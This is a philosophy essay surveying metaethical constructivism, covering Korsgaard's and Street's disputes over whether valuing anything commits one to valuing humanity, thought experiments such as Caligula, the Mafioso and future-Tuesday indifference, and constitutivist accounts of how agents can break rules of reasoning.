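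Street's objection is strong against the claim that the need for an identity is a reason to value anything. Korsgaard could reply that no actual deliberator ever gives up all her values. But it doesn't follow that there is one thing every deliberator must value, just as everyone who eats must eat some food, but there is no particular food that everyone must eat. To get from the need for some identity to the value of humanity, Korsgaard has to assume that valuing an identity involves valuing whatever makes one need it, and the neighbour who loves her village is a counterexample.

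A related problem concerns the choice between identities. Kerstein discusses a man who sees himself as a rescuer and risks his life for strangers, but thinks he could instead become an entrepreneur and concentrate on making a fortune. Korsgaard wants an account of obligation that explains to such a man why he should go on being a rescuer. But being human requires him only to have some practical identity, and either of these would do. His humanity therefore gives him no reason to remain a rescuer unless it favours that identity over the other.

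### Reasons that come with having any end

Another Kantian reply to Street uses the means-end rule that she accepts. Most means serve only some ends; a calculator, for example, helps Ann count blades of grass. But some things are necessary for pursuing any end, and being alive is the clearest example. So anyone who has any end has a reason to want to be alive. The reply follows Alan Gewirth, who in *Reason and Morality* (1978) looked for features that all actions share.

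If the reply works, Street's two readings of "must" are not the only ones. The reason to stay alive depends on having some end, so it does not hold independently of what anyone values. But it does not depend on which end someone has, so in that sense it is categorical. It may be a conceptual truth that people who have ends are committed to taking the means, but from the point of view of someone with an end, that truth has consequences for what to do.

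Street has no good reason to reject arguments of this form, but this one does not show that anyone must value humanity. An organism that values only its own death has a reason to live just long enough to bring it about. Agents also need some freedom to pursue their ends, although how much depends on what counts as freedom and as action. But they need life and freedom as means, whereas Korsgaard wanted to show that people must value humanity as an end. A hedonistic utilitarian can value his own life and freedom as means while thinking that only pleasure matters for its own sake.

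The argument is even further from showing that people must care about one another. I need my own life and freedom to pursue my ends, but pursuing them may require me to take away someone else's. Kantians who use the argument accept that they need another one to establish duties to other people.

### From my humanity to yours

Suppose Korsgaard is right that everyone must value their own humanity. If Fran thinks her humanity makes her ends worth pursuing, then to be consistent she must admit that her rival's humanity gives the rival a reason to pursue the rival's ends. But she can consistently admit this without caring whether her rival succeeds. Each might have a reason to win and no reason to help the other.

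Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it, as in "everyone has reason to promote their own pleasure", and agent-neutral otherwise, as in "everyone has reason to promote pleasure, whoever feels it". Ridge argues that the argument from Kant, even if sound, leaves open whether the value of humanity is agent-relative.

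Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough, and responds by denying that reasons were ever private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. If someone uses "S" to name a sensation that she could not describe to anyone else, and her only test for using the word correctly is whether she feels like saying it, she can never be wrong. The word then has no rule that she could follow or break, so it means nothing. Korsgaard thinks that reasons also involve rules that people can break, and that anyone can make her reasons count for another person, just as she can in principle teach another person what her words mean.

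Korsgaard thinks ordinary conversation supports the view that reasons are public. A student asks to talk to a teacher, who has to finish a letter and go home, and they agree to meet at three the next day. We would naturally say that they reasoned together and reached one decision. If reasons were private, each would have to consult their own reasons and announce the result, and they would stop when the announcements happened to match.

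Korsgaard's most important example is a person who torments a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Korsgaard says that the tormentor would resent it, not merely dislike it, and would think that the other person had an obligation to stop. He can see that if being a person is enough for him to impose this obligation, it is enough for the stranger too. Korsgaard thinks he could avoid this conclusion only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise, which he cannot do if he knows the language.

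Ridge replies that people can communicate a reason without sharing it in the sense Korsgaard's argument requires. An egoist can explain that he has reason to climb a mountain because it would benefit him. His listener can fully understand this, and might act on the same sort of reason in similar circumstances, without having any reason to help the egoist climb.

The example of the student and the teacher does not change this, because it shows only that people can reason together. People also understand each other's reasons very well when they haggle, bluff and play chess. Korsgaard would need to show that the cooperative cases, unlike the competitive ones, reveal something about reasons as such.

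Korsgaard also weakens her claim in a note, where she says that other people's demands are, strictly speaking, what Kant calls incentives. Like a person's own inclinations, they automatically come up for consideration as possible reasons. But a reflective agent can reject an inclination after considering it, so the tormentor may understand the stranger's cry and still decide that it gives him no reason to stop.

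The appeal to resentment is more convincing, although it works against fewer people. Most people think that others would wrong them by tormenting them. If they think this is because they are persons, they have to accept that they would wrong other persons by tormenting them. But someone who refuses to accept this has a conflict between values he already holds, which a Humean can recognise as easily as a Kantian. Someone who would hate being tormented and fight to make it stop, but would not think that anyone owed it to him to stop, does not have this conflict.

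### Humanity as a kind of citizenship

Korsgaard later offered a different answer to people who ask why they can't value only their own humanity. She thinks they are treating humanity as a valuable property, like intelligence. Someone can protect and develop her own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. But humanity, on this reading of Kant, is more like citizenship. If I claim the right to vote because I am a citizen, it makes no sense for me to deny that your citizenship gives you the same right.

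According to Korsgaard, people claim the standing to make their ends good by choosing them, and they claim it in virtue of their humanity. They expect others not to interfere with those ends, and even to help them when they are in need. If they claim this standing because they are rational agents, they must recognise that every other rational agent has it too. Forcing someone to do something is then like taking away their vote, and deceiving them is like tampering with their ballot. She thinks the comparison with voting even explains some duties to oneself. Developing one's talents is like being a well-informed voter, and avoiding too much alcohol is like not going to the polls drunk.

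The comparison shows much more clearly what an indifferent deliberator would have got wrong. She would be claiming a right on grounds that apply equally to everyone, while denying it to everyone else. That is inconsistent, and many selfish people probably make the same mistake.

But it is doubtful that everyone who acts claims that their choices bind other people. A thief can think a car is worth having, decide to steal it, and take steps to avoid the owner, without supposing that the owner ought to let him have it. Korsgaard is right that he will make demands on himself, such as getting up when his alarm goes off early, even if he doesn't feel like it. But those demands bind him because he made the plan, so they are no evidence that he thinks his choices bind anyone else.

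Korsgaard has another argument for duties to others, which de Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. In Gewirth's version, being an agent is enough to commit someone to valuing what she needs in order to act. If agency is enough in her case, it must be enough in every case, so she has to value what every agent needs. De Maagt finds this more promising than the argument that reasons are public, but he concludes that Korsgaard's version fails and leaves open whether another might succeed. A successful version would still have to show why I must value your agency, because if being an agent commits me to valuing my own agency, it follows most directly that being an agent commits you to valuing yours.

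Korsgaard extends her conclusion to other animals. When people choose food, comfort or the welfare of their children, she says, they treat what is good for them as good absolutely. Other animals also have things that are good for them, so she concludes that people must regard them as ends in themselves, even though only rational beings can make laws for themselves. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, objects that people may value their own animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. If so, they could value their own freedom from pain without being committed to valuing a pig's. As in Fran's case, what someone values in herself can be described in a way that leaves others out.

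Even if all of these arguments succeeded, they would leave open how much weight humanity should have. Korsgaard says that obligations from a person's more particular identities can conflict with the moral law, and that she has not shown that the moral law always wins. So someone who valued all human beings might still neglect strangers whenever their needs conflicted with those of her family. Korsgaard's argument can show that a deliberator is mistaken to think that other people count for nothing, but it does not settle whether she is mistaken to think that they count for rather little.

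### O'Neill on principles that others could follow

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian constructivist, begins with many agents who have to live alongside one another and may not share a religion, a culture or any particular values. She does not try to derive everyone's value from one agent's commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks standards of reasoning get their authority from their role in cooperation. If I offer you my reasoning, it "must exhibit patterns that others could discern", because otherwise you could not accept, reject or correct it.

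In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), O'Neill develops this into a requirement that practical principles be ones that everyone they apply to could follow. People can follow a principle in thought if they can understand it. But practical reasoning is meant to guide action, so she thinks they must also be able to adopt it. A principle of injuring or coercing others fails this test. If everyone tried to act on it, at least some people would become victims, who could not act on it because others had destroyed or restricted their ability to act.

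Indifference is harder to rule out, since everyone could leave everyone else alone. O'Neill answers that human beings are vulnerable and have plans they cannot carry out without help, so they cannot coherently want those plans to succeed and also want everyone to adopt a principle of never helping. On O'Neill's view, a deliberator who ends up indifferent to other people is relying on a principle that she could not offer for everyone to adopt. She may still value herself, and the argument does not commit her to valuing a property called humanity.

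O'Neill's approach explains why the number of agents matters. It also fits the fact that a deliberator who gives reasons to others is inviting them to assess those reasons. But requiring that others be able to understand a principle is much weaker than requiring that they be able to adopt it. "Always put yourself first" is easy to understand, so an egoist can accept O'Neill's good argument that reasoning nobody else could understand would not be reasoning at all.

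To show that the egoist is at fault, O'Neill needs the stronger requirement that his principle be one he would be willing to see everyone adopt. The egoist can ask why he should accept that requirement, since he may have no interest in recommending egoism to anyone. If he asks other people to accept his conduct as justified, he needs a principle that they could share, and most people do want this kind of acceptance. But someone who wants only obedience from others, or who hopes they won't notice what he is doing, has not asked them to accept his conduct as justified.

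### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith starts from desires rather than laws or identities. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what someone has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her to do. In several articles from the 2010s, he tried to work out what every fully rational agent would want.

Smith starts with what agents do, which is to get information about the world and use it to satisfy their desires. The better an agent does these two things, the better she is as an agent, just as a knife is better if it cuts better. An ideal agent would have the fullest possible capacities for knowing about the world and satisfying her desires, and would exercise them fully. This description doesn't yet specify what she wants, and it looks compatible with her wanting to torture people.

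Smith thinks that an agent's capacity to satisfy her desires can conflict with her capacity to know about the world. If an agent badly wants to believe that she is a great painter, whatever the evidence, she could satisfy this desire by ignoring her critics, but then she would know less about the world. Smith argues that to exercise both capacities fully, whatever else she wants, an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with her own pursuit of knowledge. Because thinking and acting take time, she also depends on her past and future selves, so she must want to help ensure that she still has both capacities later, and not to undermine them.

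The last step extends these desires to other people. An agent also depends on others, who can deceive her, injure her or help her learn. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to have these desires about herself at other times but not about other agents. So every ideal agent wants to help others have and use their capacities, and wants not to interfere with them. Everyone therefore has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever they actually want.

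If this is right, a deliberator who ends up indifferent to other people has fallen short of ideal agency, because she lacks a desire that any fully rational version of her would have. She need not have contradicted herself, as she would have on Korsgaard's view, or offered anyone a principle that they couldn't adopt. She could know a great deal and get nearly everything she wanted without noticing that she lacked this desire.

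The argument about wishful thinking has some force, because people who do not care about the truth are less likely to discover it. But an ideal agent might protect her thinking in other ways. She might be very good at recognising when she is fooling herself, or she might want the truth because it helps her get other things. Smith has to show that only a standing desire not to interfere with herself would be reliable enough.

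Extending the argument to other people is harder. If I depend on others not to deceive me, I have good reason to want them not to. It doesn't follow that I must want not to deceive them. Where people can retaliate, wanting to cooperate may be the best way to secure their help, but a powerful agent could get that help by threats, or manage without it. Smith can say that it would be arbitrary for an agent to care about her future self and not about others. The agent can answer that she, not a stranger, will be the one carrying out her plans tomorrow. Unless this difference is irrelevant to how well she knows the world and satisfies her desires in it, an ideal agent can be as selfish as an ordinary one.

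## Is a coherent and fully informed torturer making a mistake?

Philosophers test these views on invented people whose values are horrible or absurd but who have made no ordinary error. Street calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics". The best known are a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour, a man who does not care what he will suffer on future Tuesdays, and Caligula. The verdict on each depends on exactly what the example stipulates, and readers easily assume details that it rules out.

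### Caligula

Gibbard introduced the example of Caligula in 1999, in a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as someone who "aims solely to maximize the suffering of others". None of his attitudes conflict, he takes the means to his end, and he has no false beliefs. In Hopster's more detailed description, Caligula knows that torture hurts and that other people will condemn and punish him for it, and he can think of plenty of other things to do for fun.

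The point about fun applies to a slightly different Caligula, who tortures people because he enjoys it. He would have a reason to take up chess if he would enjoy it more than torture. A Caligula who aims solely at suffering has no such reason. He would keep torturing people even if it bored him, and he would happily give his throne to a more efficient torturer.

For a Humean, both versions of Caligula have reason to torture and make no error in doing so. Caligula's judgement that he has reason to torture this prisoner is correct because it follows from his aim and the facts. His ultimate aim is neither correct nor incorrect, since on Street's view a value taken on its own can't be either.

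Gibbard himself rejects this verdict, although he isn't a realist. He thinks that when people call something a reason, they are expressing their acceptance of certain norms, not reporting what follows from anyone's values. The norms he accepts forbid anyone, including Caligula, to torture, so he can say that Caligula has no reason to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Hopster quotes, finds it plausible that ordinary thinking supports Gibbard here, "even if Caligula's standpoint wholeheartedly supports torture". Someone can therefore reject independent moral facts without accepting the Humean verdict. Street's account of what a reason is commits her to it.

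Kantians have two ways to disagree with her. One is Korsgaard's argument that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, because valuing anything commits him to valuing humanity. He may never discover this if he reflects badly or lacks some relevant fact. On this view, a fully coherent Caligula is impossible in the same way as a largest prime number, which people can believe they are imagining until someone shows them the proof.

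By contrast, Stephen Engstrom, another Kantian, allows in *The Form of Practical Knowledge* (2009) that we can think of a coherent Caligula without contradiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He rules out Caligula's view by appealing to general facts about people, namely that they have moral feelings, depend on one another and need to coordinate what they do. Engstrom treats judgements about what is good as claims to knowledge, which others must be able to share, and Caligula's victims can hardly share the judgement that their agony is good.

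Engstrom's verdict has the advantage of not requiring a hidden contradiction in Caligula's values. But it relies on facts that may not be true of him. He may have no moral feelings, and if he is powerful enough, he may not need anyone's cooperation. If people's reasons must be shareable because people depend on one another, it is unclear why Caligula's must be.

The Kantians Korsgaard and Engstrom both deny that Caligula's deliberation was ideal, so neither thinks that ideal deliberation led him to the wrong values. Korsgaard thinks he missed a conflict among his commitments, while Engstrom thinks he was consistent but ignored a further requirement on practical reasoning. A realist can accept that Caligula's reasoning was faultless and still say that he reached the wrong answer. Gibbard can say the same, judging by the norms that Gibbard himself accepts.

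In practice, though, a Kantian may be almost as wary of deliberation as a realist. Suppose a panel of examiners checks Caligula for false beliefs and for conflicts among the values he reports. On Engstrom's view, Caligula could pass every check and still be wrong. He would also pass on Korsgaard's view, unless the examiners worked out what valuing anything commits him to.

### The Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen invented the example of the Mafioso in his comments on Korsgaard's lectures, published with the lectures in 1996. He called the character idealized because an expert had told him that real Mafiosi are less heroic. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour that matters as much to him as morality does to most people. He does not believe in relieving suffering just because it is suffering, or in keeping promises just because they are promises. When he has to do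 something hideous and feels like running away, he steels himself, because he would lose his sense of who he is if he ran.

Cohen is arguing against Korsgaard's claim that people have an unconditional obligation when violating it would mean losing their identity, so he does not need a perfectly coherent and informed character, as Gibbard does. The Mafioso meets Korsgaard's condition. If the threat of losing one's identity explains why a decent person must keep a promise to a dying friend, it seems to explain equally well why the Mafioso must shoot an informer.

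Korsgaard concedes that the Mafioso really is obliged to keep to his code, and doesn't merely feel obliged. On her view, people create obligations by endorsing an identity, even if their arguments for endorsing it are bad. But she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. She argues that if he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does, and this would commit him to valuing everyone else's. She adds that reflection has its own rule, to keep going until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing more to ask, and that the Mafioso stopped before he reached one.

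This answer explains why someone who leaves the Mafia might feel that he is betraying people, and why that feeling might not be mere confusion. But it is unclear what "deeper" means for a man who has to decide tonight whether to shoot. If the deeper obligation always takes priority, he should never act on the obligation to shoot, and it is hard to see what makes that obligation real. If "deeper" only means that he would discover the obligation by reflecting for longer, he may have two real obligations that conflict, with nothing to settle which he should follow.

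A Humean can agree with Korsgaard that the Mafioso should not stop reflecting too early, but they disagree about where further reflection would lead him. Suppose he says that honour matters because a man without it is contemptible, and when asked why that matters, he has nothing to add. Korsgaard thinks the value of his humanity provides a further answer, while a Humean thinks he may have reached something he values for its own sake. Korsgaard's claim that he must give up his role is therefore no stronger than her general argument that valuing anything involves valuing humanity.

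Real Mafiosi are easier to criticise than a coherent torturer. They usually love their children, and many go to church. Their code may prize loyalty but also order them to kill a loyal friend. A Humean can find conflicts in such a standpoint without assuming anything about the value of humanity.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit rules out any belief that might explain this choice. The man knows that the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would.

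Parfit thought that this man was plainly irrational. If he is, a preference can be wrong even though the person who has it is informed and consistent, and Humeans are mistaken about prudence as well as morality. One explanation of why he would be irrational is that his preference draws an arbitrary line, like a scientific theory that made a special exception for Tuesdays. But simplicity may be a virtue in theories without being one in what people care about. For example, someone can love one old house and not the identical one next door.

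Street's reply, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), argues that people find the man irrational because they have not imagined him in enough detail. Richard Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) sets out her two ways of filling in the case.

Suppose the man's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. On Monday he arranges an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does everything he can to get out of it. Foreseeing this on Monday, he might lock the doors. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so it is hard to tell whether he is being imprudent or mistreating someone else. He is also a poor example of a coherent agent, because he works against himself from one day to the next.

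Now suppose that his preferences stay the same, even on Tuesdays. He lies on the operating table in pain and does not mind. Chappell calls him Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Some odd evolutionary history has made Indy become detached from pain every Tuesday. Since he does not suffer from pain in the ordinary way on that day, booking his operations for Tuesdays no longer seems so foolish.

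Street thinks the same thing happens with other coherent eccentrics. Once we describe one accurately, she writes, he looks "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being" (quoted in Hopster). We had the strong intuition that he is making a mistake because we pictured an ordinary person with one strange preference, and the intuition weakens when we picture someone the preference fits.

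Chappell objects that Indy isn't the kind of man people have in mind when they discuss the example. In a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is sensible. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's psychology is the same all week and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. If this man wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday feels as agonizing to him as on any other day.

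To separate this man from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

1. On Tuesday the machine makes him suffer intensely, and also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday the machine makes him suffer moderately.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the first session. If Indy chooses the second, he is being sensible, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the first, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as it first seemed.

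Chappell's example is a serious problem for Street's defence. The man on the third reading seems coherent, and describing him in more detail does not make his choice any easier to understand. Street's own test also gives an odd result once he is in the machine. He is in agony and judges that he has a reason to get out, but his settled values give no weight to pain on Tuesdays, and it is Tuesday. By that test, his judgement does not withstand scrutiny because it rests on a false belief about the date, so his agony gives him no reason to get out.

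A Humean could avoid this result by giving more weight to agony itself. David Sobel holds that being in agony involves disliking it, and that disliking something is a kind of desire (discussed in Shemmer 2019, *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*). If desires like this give people reasons, the man in the machine has a reason to get out. (Street would have to revise her view to say this, because she bases reasons on judgements about reasons, not on desires.) It would still be unclear whether he has any reason on Monday to avoid the machine, when he doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesday.

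Sobel thinks Parfit's man is making a mistake. According to his "transfer principle", anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. Sobel compares this to the rule about taking the means to one's ends. Both direct people towards actions that serve concerns they already have or will have, without giving them new ones. If Sobel is right, a philosopher who bases all reasons on what people care about can still say that the man is mistaken.

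Shemmer rejects the principle. Sobel defends it by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether concerns that someone doesn't have yet should count now. The principle also seems to ask too much. Suppose someone foresees that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich, a life he now finds unattractive. Sobel's principle implies that he already has a reason to work towards that fortune.

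Shemmer proposes instead that future reasons sometimes have authority now. People often misjudge what they currently care about, so they can have good reason to adopt stable policies towards their own futures. This helps with one of Shemmer's examples, a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff and says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. He may well care more than he thinks. It helps less with Parfit's man, because Parfit stipulates his indifference.

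### What a Humean can say against Caligula

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that only realism could support the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. Street's replies appear in *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions about her article of that name. She argues that hardly any human being could be an ideally coherent torturer, and that if we imagined one in full detail, his reasons would seem less counterintuitive. She adds that his reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him and would be right to stop him.

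Hopster adds that such people are rare and that the real Caligula was probably not one of them. He had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was reflective, imaginative or well informed. He may well have been wrong by the standards of his own values. This is a good point about the emperor, but it does not apply to the imaginary Caligula, whom Gibbard invented so that this kind of criticism would fail.

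Hopster also replies that people's intuitions about creatures so unlike anyone they have met may be worthless as evidence, and that these intuitions may not favour the realist anyway. In experiments that Sarkissian and colleagues published in 2011, participants were less inclined to say that one side of a moral disagreement must be mistaken when the two sides had very different ways of life, with aliens as the extreme case. Hopster admits that nobody had yet tested people's reactions to coherent eccentrics. The two replies also conflict, because if intuitions about alien minds are worthless, experiments about aliens cannot support the Humean.

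The Humean can condemn and resist Caligula without reservation. She can call him cruel and vicious. His victims, and everyone who cares about them, have excellent reasons to overthrow him and lock him up. They can even give him a reason to release his prisoners, by credibly threatening to imprison him where he could never hurt anyone again. But that reason would come from his wish to go on torturing people. The Humean has to deny that the prisoners' agony gives him any reason to stop.

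Whether Caligula is making a mistake may matter for how people blame him, even though a realist's lecture on independent moral truth would not stop him. People who blame a wrongdoer usually think that he had a reason not to do what he did and ignored it. If they don't think this about Caligula, they may seem to be treating him like a man-eating tiger, which they would shoot without thinking that it had failed to respond to reasons. A Humean can answer that Caligula, unlike the tiger, knows what his victims are going through and hurts them because of it. That is enough to justify hating him, though it does not show that he overlooked a reason he had.

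Street's test may also seem to certify a claim that contradicts her theory. Many people are convinced that Caligula has a reason to stop, whatever he values, and this conviction might withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else they judge. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Street answers that no such conviction could survive. Anyone can ask where her values came from. Once she learns that they have a long evolutionary history, she has to explain how they came to match moral facts that hold independently of them. Street thinks realists have no good explanation. She compares a realist who assumes that her own values match the facts, and that Caligula's don't, to someone who insists without evidence that she has won the New York Lottery.

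The lottery comparison works only if Caligula's values were about as likely to be correct as anyone else's. A realist can deny this and say that the belief that agony is bad was never as unlikely to be correct as one ticket among millions is to win. Street will reply that the realist's confidence about agony is a product of evolution. Her answer to the charge that her view defeats itself therefore depends on her evolutionary argument. Someone who has carefully considered that argument and found it unconvincing may have a conviction about Caligula that passes every other test Street could set.

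Another worry is that people who accept the Humean view will become less committed to opposing the torturer, since they might have been on his side if they had started with different values. Street responds by comparing moral commitment to love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as "both contingent and compelling". A father knows that he could easily have had a different child, or none, but this doesn't make him less willing to get up at night when his daughter cries.

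Bratman objects that love can drive people without having authority over what they ought to do. For example, a woman may be helplessly in love with a man who is ruining her life and think she ought not to act on it. Her love is contingent and compelling, but this does not show it gives her good reason to stay. Street can reply that she questions her love because of other things she cares about, such as her safety and her friends. If a father's love for his child survives all his reflection, a Humean will say it has as much authority as anything can have.

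That is a good reply, but the comparison with love has another limitation. The father does not think strangers are mistaken not to love his daughter. If opposing torture is like loving someone, its opponents may have every reason to fight Caligula, but no grounds for thinking he is mistaken not to join them.

The answer also depends on what people mean when they say that the torturer "ought" to stop. In *The Formality of the Humean Authoritative Ought*, a talk at the University of St Andrews, Gill (2024) distinguishes what people ought to do to advance their long-term interests, to do their jobs well, and to be good friends. These oughts can conflict, and people at least sometimes think that one overrides all the others. Gill returned to this overriding or "authoritative" ought in a 2025 paper, "Humean Constructivism and the Authoritative Ought".

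The distinction lets a Humean say that Caligula morally ought to stop, meaning that moral standards forbid what he is doing even though he doesn't care about them. In the same way, a burglar legally ought to stay out of other people's houses even if he doesn't care about the law. But a Humean who follows Street cannot say that Caligula ought, in the authoritative sense, to stop, because his own standpoint determines which considerations override the rest for him. She can still say that everyone else authoritatively ought to stop him.

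This is enough for someone who wants to justify overthrowing Caligula. But most people who say that he ought to stop mean that he ought to all things considered, not just that the moral rules require it, and on Street's view that claim is false. A Humean could agree with them by adopting Gibbard's account of what they are doing when they say it, but she would have to give up Street's account of reasons.

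Street herself later looked for something that every agent might have reason to accept. In work from 2016 that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, she suggests that ethics would be objective if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best solution to it. The problem she considers is that agents can lose anything they are attached to. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with pure awareness, a point of view that belongs to no one in particular and is not vulnerable to loss. In her view, this leads to an ethics of compassion.

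Caligula has this problem too, since his victims can escape and he can lose his throne. But the solution would free him from frustration by ending his attachment to torture. A Caligula who enjoys torture might accept that if he were tired enough of being disappointed. One who aims only at others' suffering cares about his own peace of mind only as a means to hurting people, so he would have every reason to refuse.

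## How can a deliberator break a rule that makes deliberation what it is?

Korsgaard and Street disagree about Caligula, but both judge him by rules they consider constitutive of acting or valuing, meaning that nothing counts as acting or valuing unless it is subject to them. This way of justifying norms, called constitutivism, attracts constructivists because it doesn't seem to need independent facts about what people ought to do. But it is hard to see how anyone could break a constitutive rule.

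G. A. Cohen raised this problem in his comments on Korsgaard's lectures, and Douglas Lavin developed it in "Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error" (2004). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rule against deception. Suppose this rule is constitutive of reasoning about what to do, and a swindler carefully plans a fraud. If nobody can reason without following the rule, the swindler is not reasoning at all, so he cannot be reasoning badly, just as someone who throws chess pieces across the room is not playing chess badly. But if he is reasoning, people can reason without following the rule, so it seems not to be constitutive of reasoning.

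The same goes for final values. If nobody can value anything without valuing humanity, then Caligula either values humanity or has no values that could be wrong. If he can value torture without valuing humanity, then the Kantian's argument that he is wrong fails.

### Leaky roofs and missed checkmates

Korsgaard replies that bad actions are defective actions, and she compares them to defective houses. A house is a habitable shelter, so something that gives no shelter at all is not a house. A house with a leaky roof is still a house, but it is defective because houses are for sheltering people. A builder who skimps on the roof is building a house badly rather than doing some other activity well.

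In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard says that people who act must at least be trying to follow the principles of practical reason, though they may not fully succeed. For example, someone can try to be kind but help so tactlessly that the other person resents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether cases like this really violate a requirement or only fall short of what people expect. The tactless helper is at least trying to be kind, whereas the swindler isn't trying to be honest and Caligula doesn't seem to be trying to respect his prisoners.

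Korsgaard can answer that Caligula is committed to respecting them whether he knows it or not, but this relies on her argument for the value of humanity. The comparison with houses explains how Caligula could be at fault if that argument works, but gives no extra reason to think it does.

The comparison also suggests a limit to how bad an action can be, since a house that keeps getting worse eventually becomes a heap of rubble. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, argues that constitutivists don't have to accept such a limit. Hearts fit this view better than houses, because a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart, just a very bad one. If agents are like hearts, Caligula could ignore humanity completely and still be an agent, though a bad one. But hearts are for pumping because pumping keeps animals alive, and a constructivist can't simply assume that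 agents are for respecting people.

People can break some constitutive rules of an activity and still be doing it. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, distinguishes rules that people must follow to play chess at all from those they must follow to play it well. Someone who moves the pieces wherever she likes is not playing chess, but someone who misses an easy checkmate is still playing, though badly. Both kinds of rule are constitutive in Hanson's sense because part of what it is to play chess is that they apply to you.

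This removes the original dilemma, which assumed that a rule people can break is not constitutive. The swindler can break a rule against deception and still be reasoning, and the rule can apply to him because he is reasoning. But constructivists still have to show that the rules they care about are rules for doing the activity well. Everyone who knows chess agrees that missing a checkmate is bad play, but it is much less obvious that someone who plans a clever fraud is reasoning badly.

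### Misunderstanding the rule

Barbara Herman suggests in *Moral Literacy* (2007) that people who act badly have misrepresented a constitutive norm, not misapplied it. A doctor might think, for instance, that respecting her patients means sparing them bad news. She follows this idea carefully and consistently, but she is mistaken about what respect requires.

If Herman is right, rechecking her reasoning may not help a deliberator much. She has a good chance of noticing that she has misapplied a rule, but if she has misunderstood the rule, she will repeat the misunderstanding each time she checks. A whole profession could share the doctor's idea of respect and find nothing wrong with her reasoning.

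But a Kantian has to explain why the doctor has misunderstood respect and isn't just following a different rule. This is easy in her case because she wants to respect her patients and would be upset to learn that they felt deceived. Caligula has no such wish, so a Kantian who says that he has misunderstood the value of humanity must first show that he was trying to live by it, or that it applies to him anyway.

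### Doing sums badly

Lavin's version of the problem concerns the ability to act. Breaking a rule for action, unlike breaking a law of nature, doesn't show that the rule is false. Fix's example in *The Error Condition* is that driving on the left on Route 66 doesn't falsify American traffic law, whereas a fruit that fell too fast would falsify a formula for gravity. This difference suggests that a rule can be a norm for someone only if she can break it. But Lavin argues that if the ability to act were partly an ability to follow a rule and partly an ability to violate it, being an agent would no longer commit someone to following it.

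Lavin concludes that a rule can bind someone who is unable to break it, provided some kind of action would break it. This allows for perfectly rational beings, who have norms and never violate them. Fix thinks the mistake comes earlier, in treating rule-breaking as something further that people have a capacity to do.

For Fix, a capacity is a potential to do something that one can do well or badly. People have a capacity to walk. They also have the potential to explode if a bomb goes off nearby, but this isn't a capacity, because nobody explodes well or badly. The standard for using a capacity is determined by what it is a capacity to do. Someone adding 36 and 18 should get 54, while someone dividing 36 by 18 should get 2.

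Suppose a child adds the two numbers and gets 52. She is using her capacity to add, but imperfectly, perhaps because it is not yet fully developed. So people can break the rule that governs adding without needing a second capacity for breaking it.

This seems to me the best reply, but much then depends on which capacity someone is using. If the child writes 2, we have to know whether she is adding very badly or dividing well.

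Fix has a good argument that the standard for action in general includes taking sufficient means to one's ends, since nobody can succeed in doing anything without it. Someone who sets out to sail to the edge of the earth, for example, will fail. But Caligula succeeds in what he sets out to do, so a Kantian still has to show that respect for persons is part of the capacity he is using, and that he is like a child who writes 2 when she is supposed to be adding.

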